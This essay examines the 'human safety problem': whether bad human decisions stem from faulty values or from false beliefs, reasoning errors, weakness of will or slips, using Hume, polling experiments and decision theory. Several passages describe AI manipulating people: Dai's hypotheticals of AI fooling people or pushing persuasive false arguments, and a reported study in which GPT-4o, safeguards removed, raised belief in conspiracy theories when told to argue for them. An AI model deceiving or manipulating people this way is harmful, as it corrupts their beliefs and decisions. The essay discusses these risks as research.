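# Separating faulty values from faulty beliefs, reasoning and willpower in human decision-makers

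## The human safety problem and the parts of a decision

In AI safety research, the human safety problem is the worry that human decision-makers would produce bad outcomes even with AI that serves them faithfully, because their own judgement or values may fail. Most work in the field is about alignment, the task of preventing an AI system from pursuing something its operators never wanted. The human safety problem concerns what can still go wrong once alignment has succeeded.

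It is less clear that the person's values are at fault. People who do terrible things are often misinformed, muddled, frightened or careless, and none of these is a fault in their values. So before anyone can say how unsafe human values are, they have to work out whether bad decisions came from faulty values or from faulty beliefs, reasoning or willpower.

### Dai's and Ngo's statements of the problem

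In December 2018, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, compared people with machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. These systems often fail under distributional shift, when situations differ from those they learned from. They also fail on adversarial examples, inputs deliberately tuned to produce a wrong answer. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be any more reliable, since people also acquired their moral instincts in a narrow range of circumstances.

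A well-meaning AI could cause such failures by accident. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development fell behind, leaving them with values that no longer applied or gave more or less random answers. It could invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as with a much stronger form of video-game addiction. While trying to learn what people most want, it might in effect search for inputs that fool them, and it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also expected deliberate attacks, in which people use their own AIs to change others' values for the attackers' benefit. He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily check whether a target has accepted the new values, while defenders have to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference.

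Dai gave an example of an unfamiliar situation, in which a player finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Is it acceptable if the player saves the game first, even with no intention of resuming it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Dai doubted that gut feeling could answer these questions, and leaving the game on to be safe might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. The comparison with machine learning led him to think of people as behaving sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in the situations around it, though the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano found the analogy less telling than he did.

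In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarised the problem as one of six arguments people gave for working on AI safety. It holds that no human is safe, meaning that no one could be given absolute power and be relied on to produce a good long-term future. Ngo mentioned the idea that power corrupts, but he considered another version of the argument stronger. It makes sense to treat people in everyday life as mostly rational agents who pursue their values, but that description fails under addictive stimuli or in strange moral predicaments, which suggested to him that human values are somewhat incoherent. He thought that if his own brain ran for a billion years, his values would very likely drift to ones his original self would not endorse. He also thought that handing power to a committee would not help much. A few people together are less erratic than one, but larger groups run into the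 well-known problems of democracy, and he knew of no institution that looked dependable over millennia.

Ngo later added a note saying that he no longer really thought of this as an AI safety problem. This reclassifies the problem more than it retracts the concern, since one can believe that nobody is fit for absolute power and still consider that a political problem. Dai kept it on his own list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025), as "Power corrupts (or reveals)". The words in brackets allow for the possibility that power may not change a person at all, but only give them the opportunity to show a bad character they already had.

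The philosophers Dale and Saad raise a similar worry on historical grounds. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, they write that humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. But that track record shows how people acted, which depended on their beliefs, reasoning and willpower as well as their values. We can't tell from the record alone which of these went wrong.

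### The reply from error, and Hume

One reader objected to Dai's 2018 argument on roughly this ground. The reader expected to feel indifferent between two wholly alien situations. If someone's argument then led the reader to prefer one, it would more likely have changed the reader's understanding of the situations than the reader's values. The reader thought the same was true of ordinary hard choices. For example, someone who cannot say whether a government should spend more on schools or on hospitals is undecided mostly because they cannot predict what the money would do.

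Dai conceded part of this. He answered that human values may apply to a person's mental model of the world rather than to the world directly, so that in a sufficiently alien situation the model fails before the person applies any value. He added that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples, by fooling whatever part of the brain estimates how much good a donation does. Donors to such a charity want to help but are wrong about what helps, so at least some of Dai's cases involve faulty beliefs rather than faulty values.

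The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the principle behind this objection in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, cannot be true or false because it does not represent anything. My belief that a fruit is sweet is false if the fruit is sour, but my desire for the fruit represents nothing that could be true or false. A passion can therefore count as unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition, as with fear of something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume added, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion.

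Hume took this view to its extreme, writing that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ...", or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. He meant that if someone really has such a preference, and holds no false beliefs about what it involves, no fact or inference will show that person to be in error. He was not recommending either preference.

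It follows that many objectionable desires should be easy to cure. Hume observed that if I long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, my longing stops when you convince me that it isn't. Likewise, if I want to do something only because I expect it to bring about something else, I stop wanting to do it when I learn that it won't. Anyone who hopes that most human failings are errors is hoping that most of them would disappear in the same way once people learned the truth.

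Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume returned to the fruit and called mistakes of this kind commonly innocent, saying that nobody could regard them as "a defect in my moral character". He concluded that they could not be the source of all immorality. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he contrasted Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, with Nero, who knew that Agrippina was his mother and knew what he was doing when he had her killed. According to Hume, "flattery and a long perseverance in the most enormous crimes" had left Nero without a feeling that other people have. Dai could have used Nero as an example of someone whose values deteriorated under unlimited power and constant flattery. Hume's principle tells us how to separate errors from failures of values, but it does not imply that most failures are errors.

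### Values, means and four kinds of error

A person's values are what that person cares about for its own sake. Hume's method for finding them was to keep asking why. A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. His wish to exercise is an instrumental preference, a preference for something as a means, and it depends on what he believes exercise will do. Two people with the same values can therefore want opposite things if they disagree about what their actions will cause.

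Between a person's values and what finally happens, four kinds of error can creep in:

- A belief error is a false or badly supported belief about the facts on which a choice depends.
- A reasoning error is a faulty step from a person's beliefs and values to a conclusion about what to do.
- Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what is best, or giving up a resolution one had reason to keep.
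- An execution failure is a sound intention carried out wrongly, through a slip, a lapse or random variation in judgement.

Hume's two cases cover false beliefs and bad choices of means. They don't include weakness of will, and he would have resisted adding it, since he said that preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. When people knowingly act against their interests, Hume held, a violent passion has prevailed over a calm one, and what we call strength of mind is the habit of letting the calm passions prevail. Those who count weakness of will as an error judge the act by a different standard, the person's own view of what would be best. Execution failures have no place in Hume's account either, since they arise after the person has chosen well.

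Suppose an official approves a cheaper way to treat the drinking water in a town of 200,000 people, and forty of them die from it within a year. The savings pay for ambulances, which save ten lives.

A false report would be enough to explain this. The laboratory tested the wrong samples and told her the new treatment carried no risk. Anyone who cared about the town would have approved it on that evidence.

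Perhaps, though, the report correctly gave the yearly risk of death as 1 in 5,000, but she divided 200,000 by 5,000 and got 4 instead of 40. Weighing four deaths against ten lives saved, she concluded that the policy saved six lives on balance, when it caused thirty more deaths than it prevented. Her figures were accurate and her aims were decent, but an arithmetic error led her to the wrong conclusion.

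She may instead have done the sum correctly and concluded that she ought to refuse. Then the minister telephoned, wanting to announce the savings that week, and she signed although she thought it wrong. This is weakness of will only if she still judged that refusing was the best thing to do. If she had calmly decided that her career mattered more than forty strangers, the fault lay in her values.

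She may even have written out a refusal but put the file in the wrong tray, so the approval went out under her name.

Finally, she may have known about the forty deaths, reasoned soundly, felt no pressure and filed the order correctly, but not cared about the people who drank the water.

Different faults in a decision-maker can lead to the same policy and the same deaths, so public inquiries into disasters have to work out which faults were present. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated the 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block. Its chairman said in September 2024 that those at fault had contributed "in most cases through incompetence but in some cases through dishonesty and greed". When Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, she blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice", according to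 the legal magazine QLS Proctor. She came close to listing the components of a bad decision separately, as a bad motive, a lack of competence and a failure of nerve.

### The correction test

An investigator can find which component is responsible for a bad choice by repairing one, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the bad choice goes away. In the official's case, the first repair is to give her the true laboratory result. If she now refuses, the false report explains the deaths. If she still approves, the investigator can correct any errors in her arithmetic, then remove the minister's telephone call, then make sure the file reaches the right tray. The bad choices that remain after all four repairs are the residual, and they are the best candidates for faults of value.

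Repairs may have to be combined. An official with a false report and a habit of dropping zeros might approve the policy until somebody fixes both, so a repair that changes nothing by itself does not prove that the component was sound. A repair that does change the decision suggests that faulty values were not to blame for the original choice, but the person's values may still be faulty. An official who cares nothing for the town may still refuse to approve the policy once she reads the true report, because she expects the deaths to end her career. If she had so much power that nobody could dismiss her, which is the situation Dai and Ngo had in mind, the same report might no longer stop her.

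The test matters for AI because some of these faults are much easier to correct than others. An assistant that serves the official faithfully could flag the wrong samples, redo the division and notice the misplaced file. It might even help her stand up to the minister, if she had asked it to beforehand. But if she is indifferent to the victims, an assistant that faithfully serves her has no reason to correct her indifference.

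One limit of the test is that the components may influence each other, in which case nobody can repair one while holding the others fixed. An official who does not care about the victims has little reason to ask whether the laboratory tested the right samples. Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in ensuring that Robodebt was legal. Such ignorance looks like a belief error, but its cause may be a motive. Supplying the missing fact would change the decision, but the lack of interest would remain and could affect the next one.

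The other limit is that a person's values may not be observable apart from the errors. A writer can stipulate what the official in an invented case cares about, but anyone investigating a real case has only what the official did and said, all of it shaped by her beliefs, reasoning, will and execution. An approval that leads to forty deaths is as consistent with kindness and bad arithmetic as it is with indifference. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have formalized this difficulty as an impossibility result.

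## False beliefs that look like bad values

A voter who wants his party to close polling stations in towns that support the other side seems not to care about fair elections. But he may believe that the other side will abolish fair elections if it wins, and that closing the stations is the only way to stop it. In that case, his wish is an instrumental preference, and it is mistaken if the belief behind it is false.

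A difference in belief alone can change the voter's answer. Suppose he gives a value of 0 to democracy surviving unharmed, −60 to his own party damaging it and −100 to the other party destroying it. If his party plays fair, the other party destroys democracy with probability p, so playing fair is worth −100p to him. Breaking the rules is worth −60. He will therefore want his party to break them whenever he thinks p is greater than 0.6. A voter who puts p at 0.8 and another who puts it at 0.1 will give the pollster opposite answers, even though they value all three outcomes identically.

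A pollster who records only the answers cannot tell whether a voter would close polling stations out of fear of the other side or for the pleasure of winning. The correction test can separate these motives, but only if someone manages to change the frightened voter's mind about the other side.

### Different acts under one name

The German psychologist Karl Duncker used a similar point against ethical relativism, here the claim that different societies have conflicting basic moral standards. In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939) he argued that people judge an act as they understand it in its situation, never as a bare physical event. Societies that seem to disagree about an act often understand it differently. For example, medieval moralists condemned lending at interest, while modern ones mostly accept it. But on Duncker's account, the word "interest" covers two different arrangements. The typical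 medieval borrower he described was someone in need who spent the loan on living, whereas a modern borrower puts it into a business and pays the lender out of the profits.

In *Social Psychology* (1952), the psychologist Solomon Asch described societies in which people kill their parents while the parents are still healthy. They believe that the dead live forever in the bodily condition in which they died, so they think a devoted child should not let a parent become frail first. Asch thought that these people might care about their parents as much as outsiders care about theirs, even though an outsider who knew only about the killings would think them cruel.

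His argument holds only if such children would let their parents grow old once they lost the belief, and he had no way to test that. Cecilia Wainryb came closer to a test in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She asked schoolchildren and students to judge acts that involved harm or unfairness, and varied the facts they were told to assume, such as whether spanking helps a child to learn. Many judgements changed with the assumption, although the participants' general objection to unjustified harm did not. This is good evidence that people treat facts as premises of their moral judgements, but weaker evidence about real disputes, because assuming something for an interview is easier than coming to believe it.

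A charitable observer can also go too far and invent a belief that would excuse almost anything. The philosopher Richard Brandt guarded against this in his fieldwork for *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children in Arizona played roughly with captured birds, which often died of it, and the adults saw little wrong in this. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain their attitude, such as that birds feel no pain or receive some reward after death. He found none and concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that he and the Hopi might simply disagree about how much animal suffering matters.

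### Fear of what opponents will do

Later researchers have changed people's real beliefs and then measured their judgements again. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) asked why citizens who say they support democracy let their leaders dismantle it. They suspected that each side feared the other would dismantle it first. They called this the subversion dilemma, after the security dilemma in international relations, in which fear of attack tempts states to strike first.

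Braley and her colleagues first asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic acts, such as banning rallies or reducing the number of polling stations. On average, Democrats thought Republicans would be willing to commit 5.0 of the seven, and Republicans thought Democrats would be willing to commit 5.2. Republicans said they would be willing to commit 1.2 themselves, and Democrats 1.5 (Dizikes, 2023, *False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy*). The people who most overestimated the other party's willingness were also the most willing to commit such acts themselves, even after the researchers allowed for strength of party identity, dislike of the other party and several other influences.

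The causation behind that correlation could run either way, since someone who wants to cheat may find it comforting to think that everyone cheats. So the researchers corrected the belief. Their first experiment had 2,543 participants, according to *The Subversion Dilemma* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. One group answered seven questions about their opponents and learned after each one what the opponents had really said. This group then rated their opponents' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among people who received no feedback. Their own willingness to break democratic norms also fell, by about 25% according to Druckman's *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022). A second experiment with 1,848 people, in which upcoming questions were harder to guess, gave broadly similar results.

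Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, tested a similar correction for beliefs about violence. Across their studies, with 4,741 participants in total, people overestimated their political rivals' support for violence, or willingness to engage in it, by 245 to 442%. The correction showed participants the true figure beside their own guess. It reduced their support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44% in another, and a significant effect remained about a month later.

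Two further findings suggest that the false belief caused the support for violence. The correction had the most effect on Mernyk and colleagues' least accurate participants, and it reduced support for violence without making people dislike the other party any less. If hatred had been the cause, survey figures that left it unchanged should not have reduced that support. However, these results are all self-reported, and one of the experiments used only strong partisans. Nobody paid the participants to guess accurately, so some of the more extreme estimates may have been a way of expressing anger.

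The effect extends beyond ordinary American voters. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found it among legislators. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with Jewish and Arab citizens. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence and underestimated how much the other group opposed it. When they learned the truth, their own opposition increased.

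### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best estimate of the size of the effect. It tested Braley's correction and 24 other treatments on 32,059 Americans. Her correction reduced support for undemocratic practices more than any other treatment did. It lowered support by 5.76 points on a 100-point scale, a little over a fifth of the 26.5-point average among untreated people. It also lowered support for partisan violence by 1.62 points, from 10.8.

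The experiment does not show that the remaining four-fifths comes from values. Hearing seven survey results does not remove every false belief a voter has about the other party, and some people may not have believed the results. The experiment also left any errors of reasoning uncorrected. On the other hand, some participants may have changed their answers because they had just learned which answers were normal, without changing their views on democracy.

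The effects also faded. Two weeks later, the treatments that had reduced support for undemocratic practices kept on average only 7% of their original effect, and those that had reduced support for violence kept 53%. Druckman found that the correction could fail even within a single survey of 1,384 partisans. On its own, it worked as well as it had for Braley and Mernyk, lowering undemocratic attitudes from 27.9 to 18.0 on a 100-point scale and support for violence from 14.9 to 9.0. A second group read the same correction with a paragraph pointing out that election polls had done badly in 2020. They scored 26.1 and 14.5, not statistically different from people who read no correction. A third group read the correction with unflattering evidence about the other party, such as a poll in which most Republicans said the Capitol rioters of January 2021 were protecting democracy. They scored 24.4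 and 12.8, so most of the benefit disappeared for them too.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect democracy by correcting false beliefs, but it is a weak objection to the idea that those beliefs cause the attitudes. If people stop trusting the correction, they presumably become afraid again, and if the idea is right, their old attitudes should return too. It is harder to explain a case in which the belief changes but the attitude does not.

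In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) followed 9,810 people over time and found that their views of the other party fluctuated so much that they were unlikely to be an important cause of hostility. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from earlier work and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In new experiments on 2,846 people, changing what participants thought about the other party's demographics, policies or support for undemocratic practices had no consistent effect on animosity, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024), a summary from the journal, participants who saw false statistics that made their opponents look worse believed them but became no more hostile or violent.

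These results are hard to reconcile with Braley's and Mernyk's. This may be partly because a mistaken belief about the other party's plans gives people a reason to strike first, while one about its demographics does not. But Dias and colleagues also corrected beliefs about undemocratic practices. Since the megastudy had more than ten times as many participants, fear of opponents probably does cause some support for breaking the rules, though less than the early experiments suggested.

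Druckman also asked how far democracy rests on moral commitment, and how far on each side's expectation that the other will behave. In the arithmetic example, lowering the voter's p from 0.8 to 0.1 changes his answer, which shows that he cares about democracy. But this works only because he puts the damage done by his own party at −60. Someone who put it at −1,000 would have refused at any p. So a successful correction can show both that a false belief caused the bad choice and that the person's good behaviour depends on what they expect others to do. That dependence would be dangerous in a ruler with the sort of power that Dai and Ngo imagined, because many perpetrators of mass killings have believed that they were defending themselves.

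### When the belief changes and the attitude stays

Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in their country, and those who overestimate it most tend to be the most hostile to immigration. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) report seven experiments over 11 years in which telling people the real number made little difference to their attitudes toward immigration.

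The corrections did change beliefs. Sides wrote in Good Authority that Americans in one earlier study had put the foreign-born share at 28%, when it was really 12%. In one of the seven experiments, estimates dropped by six points among people who saw the right figure, and by eleven among people who guessed before seeing it. Attitudes did not change consistently. A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues reports that people who received the correction in 2006 became slightly more restrictive, scoring 3.74 on a five-point scale against 3.51 for those who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the correct figure became slightly less restrictive. When the researchers combined two experiments from 2010, the difference was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike the corrections in Mernyk's work on violence, this one did not have a greater effect on people with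 the largest overestimates.

Hopkins and his colleagues suggested that people's overestimates of the number of immigrants may result from their attitude to immigration. People who dislike immigration for some other reason give pollsters a number that fits how they feel. If that is right, their attitude never depended on the number, so correcting the number was bound to leave the attitude unchanged.

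The dislike may still come from some other belief, for instance about jobs or about whether newcomers learn English, rather than from their values. Sides pointed to a study in which a broader set of facts, covering immigrants' economic and linguistic assimilation as well as their numbers, did increase support for immigration. An investigator who corrects a belief that isn't causing the bad choice will find that the choice persists, and may wrongly blame the person's values.

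Fact-checks of politicians raise the same difficulty. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans corrections of claims Donald Trump made about crime and jobs during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs about crime and jobs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. A supporter could reasonably say that he had never backed Trump for his knowledge of crime statistics. Fact-checks do seem quite good at changing the beliefs they address. Coppock and colleagues (2023) tested corrections of 21 pieces of misinformation during the 2020 election and found that they reduced false beliefs by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Half of that effect was still detectable after more than two weeks.

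Sometimes people accept a correction but change their standard instead of their attitude. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, but attitudes hardly changed. The researchers found suggestive evidence that participants had revised their idea of what was acceptable in an immigrant. For example, someone who thought immigrants claim too much welfare could learn that they claim less than he believed, and decide that the lower amount is still too much.

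We would expect this pattern if the complaint had been a justification for an attitude that the person already held. It is much better evidence of something beyond a false belief than an attitude that merely doesn't change, because the researchers corrected the very fact that the participants' standard was about. But we still can't tell from it what else is involved. Carey, Nyhan and Reifler (2024) note that specific false claims often reflect a broader suspicion or distrust, which may remain after people stop believing the claim. A general belief that a group is untrustworthy is still a belief, though a single statistic will do little to refute it.

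### Arguing with the evidence that people actually have

A chatbot can ask people why they believe something before it corrects them, whereas a survey experiment gives everyone the same correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Each person then discussed the theory with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it using that person's own evidence. After three rounds, confidence in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was no higher two months later.

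In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello and his colleagues varied the instructions to learn why the conversations worked, and found that the model needed to give factual evidence and counterarguments to be effective. In another 2025 paper from the group, Esther Boissin and her colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Many conspiracy theorists therefore seem to respond to good arguments that address their own reasons for believing.

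Accurate information can also change beliefs that have become part of a political identity. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), it raised Republicans' confidence in American elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a survey experiment. The effect was about as large among the most politically engaged and lasted at least two weeks, through the 2024 election.

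These results make it harder to argue that evidence cannot persuade people with strange or partisan beliefs. They are weaker evidence about values, because the researchers mainly measured belief. A 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracies. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a slightly later OpenAI model. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The ordinary version was nearly as effective. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and a further conversation could undo the harm. Dai had worried that AI would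 corrupt people's values through clever argument, but an AI that could not change their values might still produce the same behaviour by giving them false beliefs.

### Beliefs that people want to have

So far, the false belief has come before the bad choice. The main objection to blaming beliefs is that the order may be reversed, because people believe what suits them.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that much political belief works like this. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion may lose that person friends. People therefore have a reason to believe what their group believes, and Kahan called the resulting bias identity-protective cognition. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, first circulated in 2013, he and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of figures that was easy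 to misread. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for others the same figures showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. They read the gun control table more accurately mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so Democrats and Republicans with the best numerical skills disagreed more than those with the worst.

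If this is right, correcting someone's reasoning could make their beliefs worse. But the result about skill has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the experiment in 2023 with a larger and more representative sample. People again favoured the answers that suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers did so no more than anyone else. Some of the bias may also be innocent, because a person who already has reasons to think that gun bans work may sensibly look harder at a table that seems to show they don't.

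Mistakes about political opponents can also have innocent explanations. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* points out that Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol had reason to suspect that other Republicans shared the rioters' values, though they were generalising from an unrepresentative sample. But one participant in Braley's research complained to the university's ethics board that Braley and her colleagues were spreading Republican propaganda, because they had reported that ordinary Republicans were more committed to democratic norms than Democrats tend to think. It is odd to resent such good news unless one has a motive for thinking badly of Republicans.

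The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls a more deliberate version of this "affected ignorance", which she defined in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) as choosing not to know what one can and should know. She was replying to the view that people brought up in a slave-owning society could not have known that slavery was wrong, and so were not to blame. In her view, such people were nearly always able to question the practice but preferred not to, usually because they benefited from it. Holmes found a lack of interest in whether Robodebt was legal, which looks like a modern case.

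Economists have produced affected ignorance in the laboratory. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people choose between six dollars and five for themselves. When participants could see that taking six would leave a stranger with one dollar instead of five, about three-quarters took five. The researchers then hid the stranger's payment behind a button that was free to press. Nearly half of participants did not press it, and many of those took the six dollars. An observer who saw only the final choice might have attributed it to missing information. That would have been partly right, because these participants did not know what the stranger would get, but they had chosen not to find out.

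A badly supported belief is faulty whatever caused it. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) gives the standard example. A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that she is seaworthy, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself into trusting her, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford said that the owner sincerely believed in the ship but had no right to, given the evidence. We can agree with that without any opinion about the owner's values. The ship was old and had often needed repairs, and even a surveyor who hated emigrants, if he was honest, would have concluded that the evidence didn't justify trusting her. So to tell whether the owner made a belief error, we need only compare his belief with the evidence.

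This doesn't explain why the owner's mistakes all save him money. A merely careless man would sometimes scrap a sound ship. A surveyor's report might save this ship, but as with Robodebt, the motive would still be there for the next one. To detect that motive, an investigator has to look at several of his decisions together, check whether the errors mostly go in one direction, and watch what he does when he is offered free information.

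Even then the motive need not be evil. Kahan's partisans want to keep their friends, and the shipowner may fear bankruptcy. Most people have such motives, which do harm here because the person cares too little about finding out the truth when other people's lives depend on it. A faithful AI assistant could survey all the owner's ships and tell him which ones will sink, but he could tell it to stop bringing up the subject.

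## Telling a reasoning error from a preference

Someone who has the facts right can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as the official did when she got her division wrong. We can call that an error without knowing anything about her values, because a division problem has a right answer. Most choices don't have one, so when a choice looks odd and nobody disputes the facts, an observer can usually call it either a bias, meaning a systematic error of reasoning, or a taste the observer doesn't share.

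### Coffee mugs and lotteries

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at each of a range of prices. Other students had no mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, yet the sellers' median valuation was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. The usual explanation, loss aversion, is that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it, and that only the sellers thought of the mug as theirs to lose.

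Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that already owning a mug is a good reason to value it twice as highly, but they add that this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Possibly neither is wrong. If a seller really would miss the mug, her aversion to losing it is part of what she cares about, and a price that reflects it is no more mistaken than one that reflects a liking for coffee. If she expects to miss it but will have forgotten it by the evening, she has misjudged her own feelings. The prices alone don't show which of these is true of her.

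The French economist Maurice Allais devised a more famous example. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, people imagine two situations and choose one gamble in each:

- In Situation 1, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- In Situation 2, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10 and nothing otherwise.

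Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. This contradicts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the gamble with the highest total. Let winning nothing have a value of 0, $500,000 a value of a, and $2,500,000 a value of b. Under the theory, preferring Gamble 1 implies that a is greater than 0.89a + 0.10b, so 0.11a is greater than 0.10b. Preferring Gamble 4 implies that 0.10b is greater than 0.11a. No values of a and b satisfy both conditions, however cautious the person is.

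Savage had made these choices himself when he first met the problem, which was awkward because he had written a set of axioms that ruled them out. He then imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with the prizes arranged like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
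| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so Savage thought they could not be a reason for picking either. Without those tickets, the two situations are identical. Savage concluded he had made an error and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be mistaken, but thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

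Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. A woman who turns down a certain $500,000 and then draws ticket 1 goes home with nothing and knows it was her own doing. In Situation 2 she would probably have won nothing anyway. If she cares about avoiding that regret, winning nothing is a worse outcome in Situation 1 than in Situation 2, so she hasn't contradicted herself.

This defence can excuse any pattern of choices, because any pattern is consistent if we describe the outcomes finely enough. Nobody would then ever count as making a reasoning error. So we need a way to tell whether the finer description captures something the person cares about.

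### Asking the person

In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing the analysis. If they understand which rule they broke but stand by the choice, it is rational for them. The same choices between gambles can therefore be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais.

This is the correction test applied to reasoning. If someone showed the official her division, she would presumably want to withdraw her approval. The criterion is attractive partly because investigators can apply it without relying on their own views about how much anyone should care about regret or mugs.

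Testing whether someone sticks to a choice after hearing an explanation can misclassify people in two ways. Someone who sticks to the choice because they did not follow the explanation counts as rational, a consequence Gilboa accepted. Someone who gives way because the experimenter seems to expect it counts as having made an error. The test also suits calm, abstract choices better than tempting ones, since people may abandon a sound plan as the temptation gets closer.

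Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran the most influential experiment of this kind, with 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first offered participants six rules for choosing between lotteries. Participants who accepted a rule let the experimenters use it to make a choice for them, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so participants were not just agreeing to everything.

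The students then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show people breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the students saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Accepted it | Of those, broke it at least once | Violations where they changed the choice | Violations where they dropped the rule | Violations they left alone |
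|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: choose the same way every time | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of reaching each prize | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
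| Independence: if you choose A over B, do so when both are mixed with the same third lottery | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: don't let a part that both lotteries share affect the choice | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

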